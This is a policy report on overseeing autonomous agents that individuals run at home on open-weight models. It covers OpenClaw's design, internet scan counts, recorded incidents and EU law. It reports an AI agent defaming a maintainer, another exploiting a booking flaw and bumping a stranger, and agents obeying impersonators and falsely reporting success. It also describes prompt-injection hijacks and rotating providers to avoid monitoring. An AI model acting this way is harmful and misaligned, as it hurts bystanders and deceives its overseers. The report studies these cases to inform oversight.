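# Oversight of autonomous AI agents that individuals run at home on open-weight models

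## What a home-run agent is and what supervision it lacks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Usually a company hosts the model, and the agent sends the company a request over the internet for every step. Individuals can now do without the company by running the agent on a home computer, or on a server they rent and control, with an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and alter it. A home-run agent can stay online for days, write to strangers, change files and spend money. Nobody oversees it except its operator, the person who set it up.

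Many operators are hobbyists with ordinary purposes, such as sorting email, and it is unclear what light oversight would suit them. Other hobbies have raised similar questions. Governments license amateur radio operators, while community biology, which amateurs do outside universities and companies, has relied mostly on voluntary codes. How useful either precedent is depends on what a home-run agent is, technically, and on which checks disappear when no company hosts the model. There is little direct evidence about people who run models at home, because researchers have mostly studied people whose agents call a commercial model, and those findings may not apply to both groups.

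### Open weights on home hardware

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, its parameters. Whoever holds the file can run the model without telling its developer. The practical obstacle is memory. The number of bytes a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common precision for published weights, a model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes, more than many home graphics cards have. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by rounding every parameter to a coarser scale, often about 4 bits. The same model then needs about 4 gigabytes plus some working space, and loses a little accuracy.

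People who run their own models have largely settled on this compromise. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, surveyed machines running Ollama, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. Of the quantisations it found, 72% were in 4-bit formats and 19% in 16-bit formats. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the machines, and smaller models were nearly as common.

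Memory also limits the size of the model a person can run at home. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and one with 600 billion needs 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than a single home graphics card holds. So a person who wants an open-weight model can run a small one at home, where nobody else sees what it does, or use a much larger one on the servers of a company that rents out access. The small model is generally weaker, which may well restrain home-run agents more than any current rule does, though nobody designed it as a restraint. This restraint weakens when a developer publishes a better model of the same size, because home machines can run it as easily as the old one.

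### The program around the model

A model by itself only produces text. An agent framework is software that turns that text into actions by giving the model tools, a memory and a schedule. The most important example here is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent frameworks, describes OpenClaw's architecture as of March 2026. OpenClaw is a single long-running background program. A gateway accepts connections, by default only from the same machine, and adapters link it to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram so that the operator can give orders by text message. The model reads an order, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again. The component that executes the tools has all the rights of the operator's own user account, so the agent can do whatever the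 operator could do at the keyboard. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT or Gemini over the internet, or with a local model through Ollama.

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in plain text files in the operator's home folder. SOUL.md contains the agent's personality and rules of conduct, and MEMORY.md contains its accumulated knowledge. The framework loads both into the model's input at start-up. The files are easy to inspect but also easy to tamper with, and anyone who adds a line to either file changes the agent's behaviour from then on. The same folder holds access keys for the operator's other accounts, also in plain text.

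A skill is an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. It may contain program code or only written instructions. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, held more than 40,000 skills by April 2026. At the time of a large malware campaign there that February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

OpenClaw had more than three million monthly users by late April 2026, according to Li and colleagues. That figure includes users of every model, and OpenClaw began as a front end for Claude, so it is only an upper bound on how many OpenClaw users run their agents on open weights at home. Since then, moving an agent from a commercial model to a local one has become easier and no longer takes much technical skill. Version 2.0 detects local models on the user's machine at first start, alongside ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, according to *OpenAI cuts off Cursor*,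 an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. OpenClaw's *Release notes* describe a guided set-up that picks a local model to suit the computer and checks that it can use tools.

### One cycle of the loop

Unlike a chatbot, OpenClaw acts even when nobody has sent it a message. For much of 2026, a timer its developers call the heartbeat activated the agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day.

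1. The timer fires, and the framework checks whether the turn should run at all. In the version that OpenClaw's *Automation* documents, from August 2026, it skips the turn if the agent's notes for the check are empty and postpones it if the agent is busy.
2. The framework sends the model a fixed message as if the operator had typed it. In January 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the message began "Read HEARTBEAT.md if exists. Consider outstanding tasks." It also asked for an occasional check on the human during the day. HEARTBEAT.md was a checklist in the agent's folder.
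3. The model receives this message together with the main conversation so far, and works through the list: the inbox, the calendar, new notifications.
4. Where an item calls for action, the model picks a tool, the framework executes it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Li and colleagues found no default limit on the number of steps.
5. The model ends the turn with a message to the operator or, if nothing needs attention, with the code word HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw filters out before it reaches the chat.

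An operator who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the agent did nothing during a cycle or acted and had nothing to report. In the August version, OpenClaw also didn't record heartbeat turns in the ledger it used for its other background work.

OpenClaw's developers have since replaced the separate heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, as OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* documents for the version from early December 2026. The framework no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. The operator can list, edit or delete a periodic check, and its runs are recorded in a history. A job can also have limits, such as permitted hours or a rule to wait until the agent is idle. These changes help an operator who wants to inspect the checks. But the scheduler also gives the model more discretion, because on some jobs the model can choose, within bounds, when its next check will happen.

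Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, shares this design with OpenClaw. Its heartbeat inserts a recurring message between the turns of a conversation. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the heartbeat can resume automatically after the program restarts.

A skill can also add its own instructions to the agent's loop. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's skill told the agent to add a line to HEARTBEAT.md, which made it download a fresh set of instructions from Moltbook's server every half-hour and follow them. Operators agreed once, at installation, and the site's owners could then change the routine of more than 120,000 agents without asking anybody. Many of those agents may have run on commercial models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model.

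### What a hosting company sees

A company that hosts a model is well placed to supervise an agent because every request for a next step passes through its servers. SentinelLABS lists the means: terms of use, rate limits, content filters, usage records, and staff who look for abuse and respond to incidents. The company can close the account of someone who breaks its rules, and it has a billing record, which for a private person usually means a name and a payment card. These measures work even if the operator is careless or dishonest.

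These checks still apply, but are weaker, when the operator rents an open-weight model from several companies. Any of these companies can host the same weights, so the operator can split requests among them or switch from one to another.

| Check | A company's own hosted model | Open-weight model rented from several providers | Model on the operator's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | One company can see every request | Each provider can see only its own share | No outside view of the requests |
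| Account bans | The agent loses that model | The operator moves to another host of the same weights | No account to close |
| Rate limits | One ceiling | Several ceilings, which add up | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Billing records | One payer, one record of use | Partial records at several companies | No record of use |

The rental column is inferred from how the arrangement works, and it would be too pessimistic if providers pooled their abuse reports. But some people already spread their agents over several companies. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had built or modified AI companions with agent abilities. Five of them kept the agent's persona and records separate from any one model, so the agent could move between models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A ban by one provider would inconvenience these people, but their agents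 would keep their names, memories and contacts.

A local model has no provider to do any of this. The only remaining safeguard is the developer's training of the model to refuse certain requests, and the operator can work around that too. SentinelLABS and Censys found at least 201 machines with standard "uncensored" instructions that remove the model's safeguards. The true number is surely higher, since the researchers could only see instructions that machines returned when queried.

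A rented server is an intermediate case. The hosting company knows who pays for the machine and can switch it off, but it doesn't normally read what the model writes. Even an agent with a local model sends email through a mail service and makes purchases through a shop and a bank. These services can refuse or report what they see, but they see only single actions, while a company running the model for the user could see the whole chain of requests that led to them.

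### What internet scans have counted

Nobody can count home-run agents directly, because a machine that only makes outgoing connections looks much like any other home computer. But researchers can count machines that accept connections from strangers. By default, Ollama listens only to the computer it runs on, and changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for machines with that setting changed and recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries.

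Most of these hosts appeared only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once, while a core of about 23,000, or 13%, produced nearly 76% of the sightings. The count of core hosts is more reliable, because home internet addresses change from time to time and some of the hosts seen once may be machines already counted under another address.

When the researchers sorted hosts by type of network, 56% were on the networks of fixed-line telecoms companies, which include home internet providers. When they grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were on those of the largest cloud companies. Hobbyists at home thus account for perhaps a third of the hosts and at most a little over half. Machines on home and telecom networks held more models on average but were less often running one when scanned, which fits people who collect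 models and use them in the evening.

The researchers could not determine the network type for 16% of hosts under one classification and 19% under the other. SentinelLABS describes these hosts, nearly one-fifth of the total, as anonymous. Many more hosts cannot be traced to a responsible person from the address alone, because even a correctly classified home IP address identifies only the internet provider, and finding the household requires the provider's subscriber records.

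The supply of models, by contrast, is concentrated. Three model families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, ranked first, second and third on every measure the researchers tried. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", in which accountability is spread across thousands of homes and server closets that all depend on models released by a handful of developers.

About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to trigger other software. This seems to be weaker evidence that people have connected these systems to outside programs and files than SentinelLABS takes it to be. The figure comes from metadata listing the operations each host supports, and a model that can call tools does nothing with them until somebody attaches a framework. Working agents are more likely to be found among the roughly 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with 87% average uptime.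 But these are still model servers, and any of them may serve one agent, several agents, a chat window or an abandoned experiment. The scan also misses every operator who left Ollama's default setting alone, presumably including most of the careful ones.

Exposure also makes it harder to hold operators responsible. A stranger can send work to an open host for free while the owner pays for the electricity. If the model controls tools, the traffic can appear to come from an ordinary household, and the address then leads to an owner whose only mistake was a wrong setting.

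Later counts of OpenClaw itself are larger. Li and colleagues cite live checks in late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances on the open internet, more than 15,000 of which attackers could take over through known flaws. This count is more relevant here because it covers agents rather than bare model servers, although it doesn't separate agents on local models from those on commercial ones. With three million monthly users, it would mean one exposed instance for every six users, which is surprisingly high for a program that accepts only local connections by default. Li and colleagues attribute this to misconfigured software containers, installation on cloud servers and deliberate exposure.

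### How operators supervise in practice

Without a hosting company, supervision falls to the operator. OpenClaw can ask for confirmation before it runs a command or deletes a file. But according to a Microsoft security assessment that Li and colleagues cite, most users tell it to approve all later actions of a given type. Nobody then reviews those actions before they take effect. People seem to drift into this unattended operation because it is convenient.

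Asking for confirmation has not always protected careful operators either. Researchers catalogued a flaw in 2026 in which an "allow always" approval applied to an outer command, so an attacker could later swap the command inside it without triggering a new approval request. OpenClaw now ties approval of a watcher, a long-running job that reacts to a stream of events, to one specific command. That one approval still lasts for the watcher's whole lifetime, including automatic restarts.

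Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source agent projects, without running them, and interviewed ten operators, all women aged 19 to 37. Nine described their agent as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they began. Seven had set their agent to wake on a schedule, and nine had let it act on files, services or devices. All ten used commercial models, at least in part.

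The code review found that the program enforces some limits on an agent, while others are only instructions in the prompt. This difference matters for any rule about safe operation. In an assistant called Sentient, the program holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model writes. Another assistant, GAIA, instructs the model to stop silently if it is triggered by mistake, but no code enforces this. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat normally sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs an explicit marker for "no action". OpenClaw's recurring check uses both methods. Code makes the check wait for idle time and skip an empty list, but only the prompt tells the model to stay quiet when there is nothing useful to do. A user can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit is in place.

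Many of the interviewees' own controls were advisory. One woman's agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and since then it has generally consulted her first, but this arrangement depends on the model continuing to follow it. Another woman deleted much of the system prompt, the standing instructions that govern her agent, because the agent had complained that it was too controlling. A third set up an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She saw this as respecting the agent's privacy, but it meant the pen pals could receive messages that no human had checked.

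Some controls were firmer. One participant's agent had to ask her before paying for a takeaway, and she reviewed its routine activity after the fact. Another participant restricted her agent to read-only access after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues found that enforced limits typically came only after something had gone wrong.

The study's ten women came from one social media platform and nearly all were in love with their agents, so they are a poor sample of hobbyists. Someone whose agent sorts invoices, for example, has no reason to grant it private letters. However, the weakness of prompt-level limits has little to do with romance. It also appeared in the task-oriented assistants, and people without programming experience will tend to write their rules in prose because that is easiest. The women also had commercial providers'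 safeguards in addition to their own rules. An operator with a purely local model would lack those safeguards.

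## Harms recorded so far and how they came about

Agents run by private individuals have already harmed bystanders, and sometimes their own operators. The public record is short, and nearly all of it dates from 2026. The cases are easiest to sort by cause. Some operators are careless, for example giving an agent more access than its task needs. Some agents do damage that their operators neither asked for nor foresaw. Outsiders can hijack an agent, usually by getting it to read text that contains instructions. And some people use agents to attack others on purpose. Many cases have more than one of these causes, but the distinction matters for oversight because advice that would help a careless operator would not stop a malicious one.

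Most of the incidents below involved commercial models, and none involved an agent known to run wholly on open weights at home. In the best-documented case, the operator switched between models from several companies. The incidents are still relevant to home-run agents because the agent framework, the schedule and the personality file work in much the same way whatever the model. Break-ins by AI companies' own test models, such as those described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), are a separate problem.

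### Careless set-ups

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting messages from her inbox in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she had told it to confirm before acting. She sent an order to stop from her phone, but it had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

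It may be harsh to call Yue careless, since she had foreseen the danger and instructed the model about it. But the instruction was only text, and no code enforced it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions, and so would a program that held them until she pressed a button. If someone with her job can make this mistake, hobbyists will make it too, and better information alone probably won't stop them.

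Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found that hundreds of operators had left their OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. This is worse than exposing a bare model server, because a visitor to the panel can read months of private messages and the agent's entire configuration, including the keys to the operator's other accounts. The visitor can also write to the operator's contacts in the operator's name, or filter what the operator sees. O'Reilly described what an attacker could do with this access, not what any attacker had done, so his finding doesn't establish how many people were harmed.

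### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented case of unplanned conduct concerns Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a change to matplotlib's code. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor performance improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's maintainers want every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code.

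The agent answered with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for grounds to call him a hypocrite, and the wider web for personal information. The post mixed this material with invented details. It blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice, and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". A second post drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

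Nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh asked its operator to come forward and everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. He also reconstructed when it had been active from its public GitHub activity, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after it started.

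The operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It was an OpenClaw instance running on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This was a sensible way to protect the operator's data, but it did not protect other people. The operator also rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This is therefore not a purely open-weight case, and the published statements don't name the models. But the rotation had some of the effect of running a model at home, because each provider had only part of the record.

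The operator deliberately supervised the agent very little. The operator had told it to create and manage its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, including finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. The agent also kept a blog, so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described this involvement as "five to ten word replies". After complaints about the attack came in, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after it published the attack, and the operator has not explained why. Its GitHub account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

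The operator also released SOUL.md, the agent's personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the rules "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The only restrictions were "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training, so a provider screening for them would have found nothing wrong. Like OpenClaw's default version, the file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, and the agent may have written them.

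The damage was mostly to Shambaugh's reputation, and he contained it. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, and he had the time and knowledge to spend hours drafting a reply that same day, which most targets wouldn't. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute still took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to retract the article. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which interviewed him, also counts his loss of privacy as a harm.

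### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh puts a 75% probability on the agent having written and published the post without instruction or approval, whether the operator wrote a combative personality file or the file gradually became combative through the agent's own edits. He puts 20% on the operator having directed the attack, or having foreseen and approved it, and 5% on a human having posed as an agent.

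The 5% figure seems about right, or even too high. Few people could keep up regular activity for 59 hours, and the research and two long posts followed each other faster than a person could have written them. The operator's own statement also reads differently from the agent's posts, with spelling mistakes, a looser style, and curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

The evidence against a directing operator is weaker. The schedule shows that a program was running, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point during those 59 hours, and an order to attack someone fits easily into five to ten words. The only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub, and the personality file comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down the matter. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks unconnected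 opportunists are more likely to be responsible. But the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it, and the operator had little reason to expect an audience. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% is reasonable and he knows the case well, but he was the victim and the estimate is only one person's judgement.

Under either of the more likely explanations, the operator could have prevented the attack by reading the post before it went out, whether or not the law would find the operator at fault. The explanation matters for oversight mainly because it affects the remedy. A negligent operator might welcome a default setting that holds back posts about named people, while someone who wanted the attack would switch that setting off.

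A later case of unplanned conduct, with a known operator, involved a gym booking in Australia. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) relays a report by the broadcaster ABC about a man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company. Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to get him a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do. The victim lost very little, but the case shows how a harmless request can lead an agent to break into a system when the usual way to fulfil it is unavailable. The case also gives reason not to expect too much of hosted models, because Anthropic's safeguards applied to this agent and did not stop it.

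### What Moltbook showed

Shambaugh supports his 5% estimate partly by citing Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where he says humans posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of activity. This figure matters beyond his case because Moltbook is the largest public record of what OpenClaw agents do, and reports from the site of agents founding a religion or declaring war on humanity shaped the early debate about them.

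The estimate comes from Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, who used the agents' schedule to separate the ones acting alone from the ones with a person prompting them. An agent that follows a timer should post at fairly even intervals. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, give or take one, scores 0.25. Long silences broken by bursts push the score above 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence:

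- 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous.
- 54.8% looked human-influenced.
- 29.9% fell in between.

Li's data do not establish the popular claim that humans produced about half of Moltbook's activity. Li measured a share of agents, not of posts, and a person who tells an agent to post something does not necessarily write it. Uneven timing can also have technical causes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran their own OpenClaw agents in the same month and found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start.

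Li's strongest evidence comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which every operator had to log their agent back in by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, far more than usual. Agents with irregular timing therefore seem to have more attentive operators. But Li found no link between an agent's timing and either the promotional language in its posts or its owner's profile, two other possible signs of human involvement. A cautious conclusion is that people prompted roughly half of the more active agents at least some of the time.

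Li's other findings are more useful for deciding whom to oversee. The breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or 88 agents per account. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments Li collected. None of the six sensational stories Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many people are responsible for them, and an agent's most alarming posts may be jokes by its operator.

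*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. Agents had published access keys, passwords and seed phrases (the lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet) on pages anyone could read. The software that removed personal information from the collected text altered 0.47% of text fields. That share also includes less sensitive information than passwords, and it doesn't show how many of the keys worked.

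Brach and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Moltbook looks like a "harmless slopocalypse", with some remaining risk from rare events. They base this largely on an experiment in which they trained an open-weight model on Moltbook posts. The model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.366 to 0.187, but training on Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much. This is reassuring about future models, but it does not address the harm to an operator whose agent publishes a wallet's seed phrase.

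Zerhoudi and colleagues, who followed the site for 40 days, also found leaked credentials, instructions for guessing passwords on remote machines, and designs for teams of attacking agents. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, so the voting system that was supposed to filter content filtered out almost nothing. The site's operators were able to influence the agents. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they executed, but a change to a rate limit altered their behaviour immediately.

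### Agents that outsiders take over

An agent that reads messages from strangers can mistake them for instructions. Krebs on Security explains that the programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent run at home that handles email has all three from the first day. Agents could also read hostile text on Moltbook, where one analysis that Li cites found injected instructions in 2.6% of the content.

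The best-documented real-world hijacking began with a company's agent and ended on private machines. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used Claude to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this process by filing one. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. By exploiting several other flaws, the attacker got the package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers then installed a copy of OpenClaw with full access to the system. Their owners became operators of an agent without knowing it, which complicates any rule that puts duties on the operator. Krebs on Security does not report what those copies did.

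*Agents of Chaos* shows in more detail how outsiders gain control. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated rented machines. Each agent had persistent memory, a Discord chat account, access to email and an unrestricted command line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus. This is the closest the record comes to testing open-weight agents run at home, but Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, hosted the model. Moonshot's service cut off one agent's replies on subjects such as Hong Kong politics, which a local copy of the model would not do in the same way.

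The paper presents eleven case studies, most of which show an agent obeying the wrong person. In one, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel they already shared, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted the name as genuine, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but supplied the whole email, including the number, when a researcher asked for it.

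In a third, slower attack, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and the researcher later added "holidays" with special rules of behaviour. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also expelled people from the server because their names had appeared on a list of banned members. Moltbook's remote instruction file gave the site similar control over its agents.

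One test resembles the attack on Shambaugh. A researcher impersonating Ash's owner told Ash that a named person was planning violence and asked it to tell others. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes other participants were asking about the message. None of Shambaugh's three explanations involves a stranger ordering the attack, and nothing in his evidence suggests that one did. But MJ Rathbun read strangers' comments all day, and the test shows that an agent can follow such an order.

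Other cases involved waste and false reports more than takeover. A researcher told two agents to relay each other's messages, and they kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. The agent Ash promised to keep a secret, then tried to delete the email containing it by resetting its own mail program. Ash reported success, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's site. Such false reports are a problem for operators who supervise by reading summaries, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the blog.

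The study shows that these failures can happen, and Shapira and colleagues claim no more than that. They calculated no failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They describe five attacks that failed. In one, an agent rejected more than a dozen attempts to pass off fake system commands as authoritative. In another, an agent refused to forge an email's sender. In a third, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation. The conditions were in some ways harsher than at home, with expert attackers and no restrictions on tools. The eleventh case took place after the two weeks were over.

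The case counts are a poor basis for comparing the models. Nine of the eleven cases involve an agent on Kimi and three involve an agent on Claude, but the researchers chose their own targets and kept returning to Ash, so the difference mostly reflects where they spent their time. The study also provides little evidence about unattended operation, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used their schedules to pursue goals alone, even when told to.

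### Deliberate misuse

In the most detailed cases of deliberate misuse, the attackers used commercial AI. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who broke into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The attacker used one AI service to plan attacks and build tools, and a second for help moving through a particular victim's network, according to AWS's account in Krebs on Security. The attacker once gave a service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working passwords. In June, *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reported that another amateur had done something similar with agents from two companies.

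These attackers meant to do harm, unlike hobbyists whose projects went wrong, and a code of conduct would not have deterred them. Company supervision did not prevent the attacks either, perhaps because each company saw only part of the work, as with MJ Rathbun. Basic security was more effective. The FortiGate attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords with no second factor, and moved on to easier targets whenever a network had stronger defences.

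### Why the record has no clear open-weight case

No incidents have been traced to a private operator's local model. Such agents may do less harm, since the models that fit on home hardware are weaker and fewer people use them. Or they may do harm that nobody can link to them. A local model leaves no usage records with a provider, and a victim usually can't tell from a message or a blog post which model produced it. Even in Shambaugh's case, the public learned about the set-up only because the operator chose to describe it. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so the lack of traced incidents is weak evidence that home-run agents are safe.

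*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test that shows one way a local model can fail. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. When Saxton asked for a garage light that wasn't on the list, the model produced a command to switch it on. Nothing was connected, and six prompts in one evening are weak evidence about larger models. But the limit existed only in the prompt, the same weakness as when Yue lost her emails. Saxton also relays evidence on the worst case, an Anthropic finding from October 2026 that small models can spread between cheap devices under permissive test conditions, although the researchers stressed that they did not yet have a full rogue replicator.

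The last column of the table is a judgement based on the facts of each case, since nobody has tested these remedies on the incidents.

| Cause | Victim | Could anyone find the operator? | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: the deleted inbox | Yue, the operator | Yes, she told the story herself | Deletions that wait for approval in code, and a stop command that works from a phone |
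| Unplanned conduct: MJ Rathbun | Shambaugh | Not by name; the operator came forward anonymously | Human review of posts about named people, if the operator did not want the attack |
| Unplanned conduct: the gym booking | Another person on the waiting list | Yes | Approval before changes to other people's bookings, and a repair of the booking software |
| Hijacking: the Cline update | Owners of thousands of computers | Cline, yes; the attacker remains unnamed in the account | No power for strangers' bug reports to trigger an agent that can install software |
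| Deliberate misuse: the FortiGate break-ins | Owners of more than 600 devices | AWS's account gives a language but no name | Closed management ports and a second login factor |

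## What existing law asks of a private operator

In the EU, the United States, China and Singapore, a private person can generally start an agent at home without permission. The law mostly assigns responsibility after something goes wrong, and governments have added advice on avoiding trouble. Few of these rules depend on whether the agent runs on open weights or a commercial model.

### The EU's exception for personal use

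The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop AI systems and bring them to market or into service, and deployers, who use them. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, which exempts hobbyists who run agents at home. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page gives this definition and adds that using a system may affect people other than the deployer, so the legislators evidently knew this when they made the exemption.

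The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain who qualifies:

1. The operator must be a private individual. Someone who runs an agent on behalf of a business doesn't qualify.
2. The activity must be non-professional. Any business, trade or freelance work is professional, and so is anything that brings in money regularly.
3. The activity must also be personal. Crime never counts as personal, even if nobody profits from it. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection law, can stay within the exception, but the other law still applies.
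4. For an operator who meets these conditions, the deployer's duties fall away. The provider of the same system keeps its own duties.

For most home agents, the exception removes few duties. The Act requires deployers to arrange human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Deployers of other systems mainly have to label deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. A small business that uses OpenClaw to sort its email therefore has hardly more to do under the Act than a hobbyist. If the EU abolished the exception, home operators would have to label more of what their agents publish but would not have to supervise those agents more closely.

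The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) interpret the exception broadly. Their examples of exempt use include a student who has AI write homework and a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. A draft from May had treated a deepfake as no longer purely personal once its maker published it. The change matters here because much of what agents do, such as posting and commenting, is public.

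These guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU could read the exception more narrowly, as it has already done with similar wording in data protection law. In Lindqvist (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had posted details about colleagues on a home page, and the court held that publishing to an unlimited audience was not a personal or household activity. An agent's public post about a named person can therefore fall under EU data protection law even if the AI Act exempts the operator.

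The exception for personal activity survived the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and sponsored by Microsoft, still includes the same wording in its definition of a deployer. The omnibus postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027. It also gave providers of existing generative systems until December 2, 2026 to mark their output in a machine-readable way. That date has passed, so all of the Act's transparency duties now apply.

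### Publishing an agent or earning money from it

An operator who starts to earn money regularly from an agent becomes a deployer and must provide those labels to the public. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small businesses, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The rules can also apply to operators outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the output. The Commission considers posting a deepfake on the open internet enough to meet this condition.

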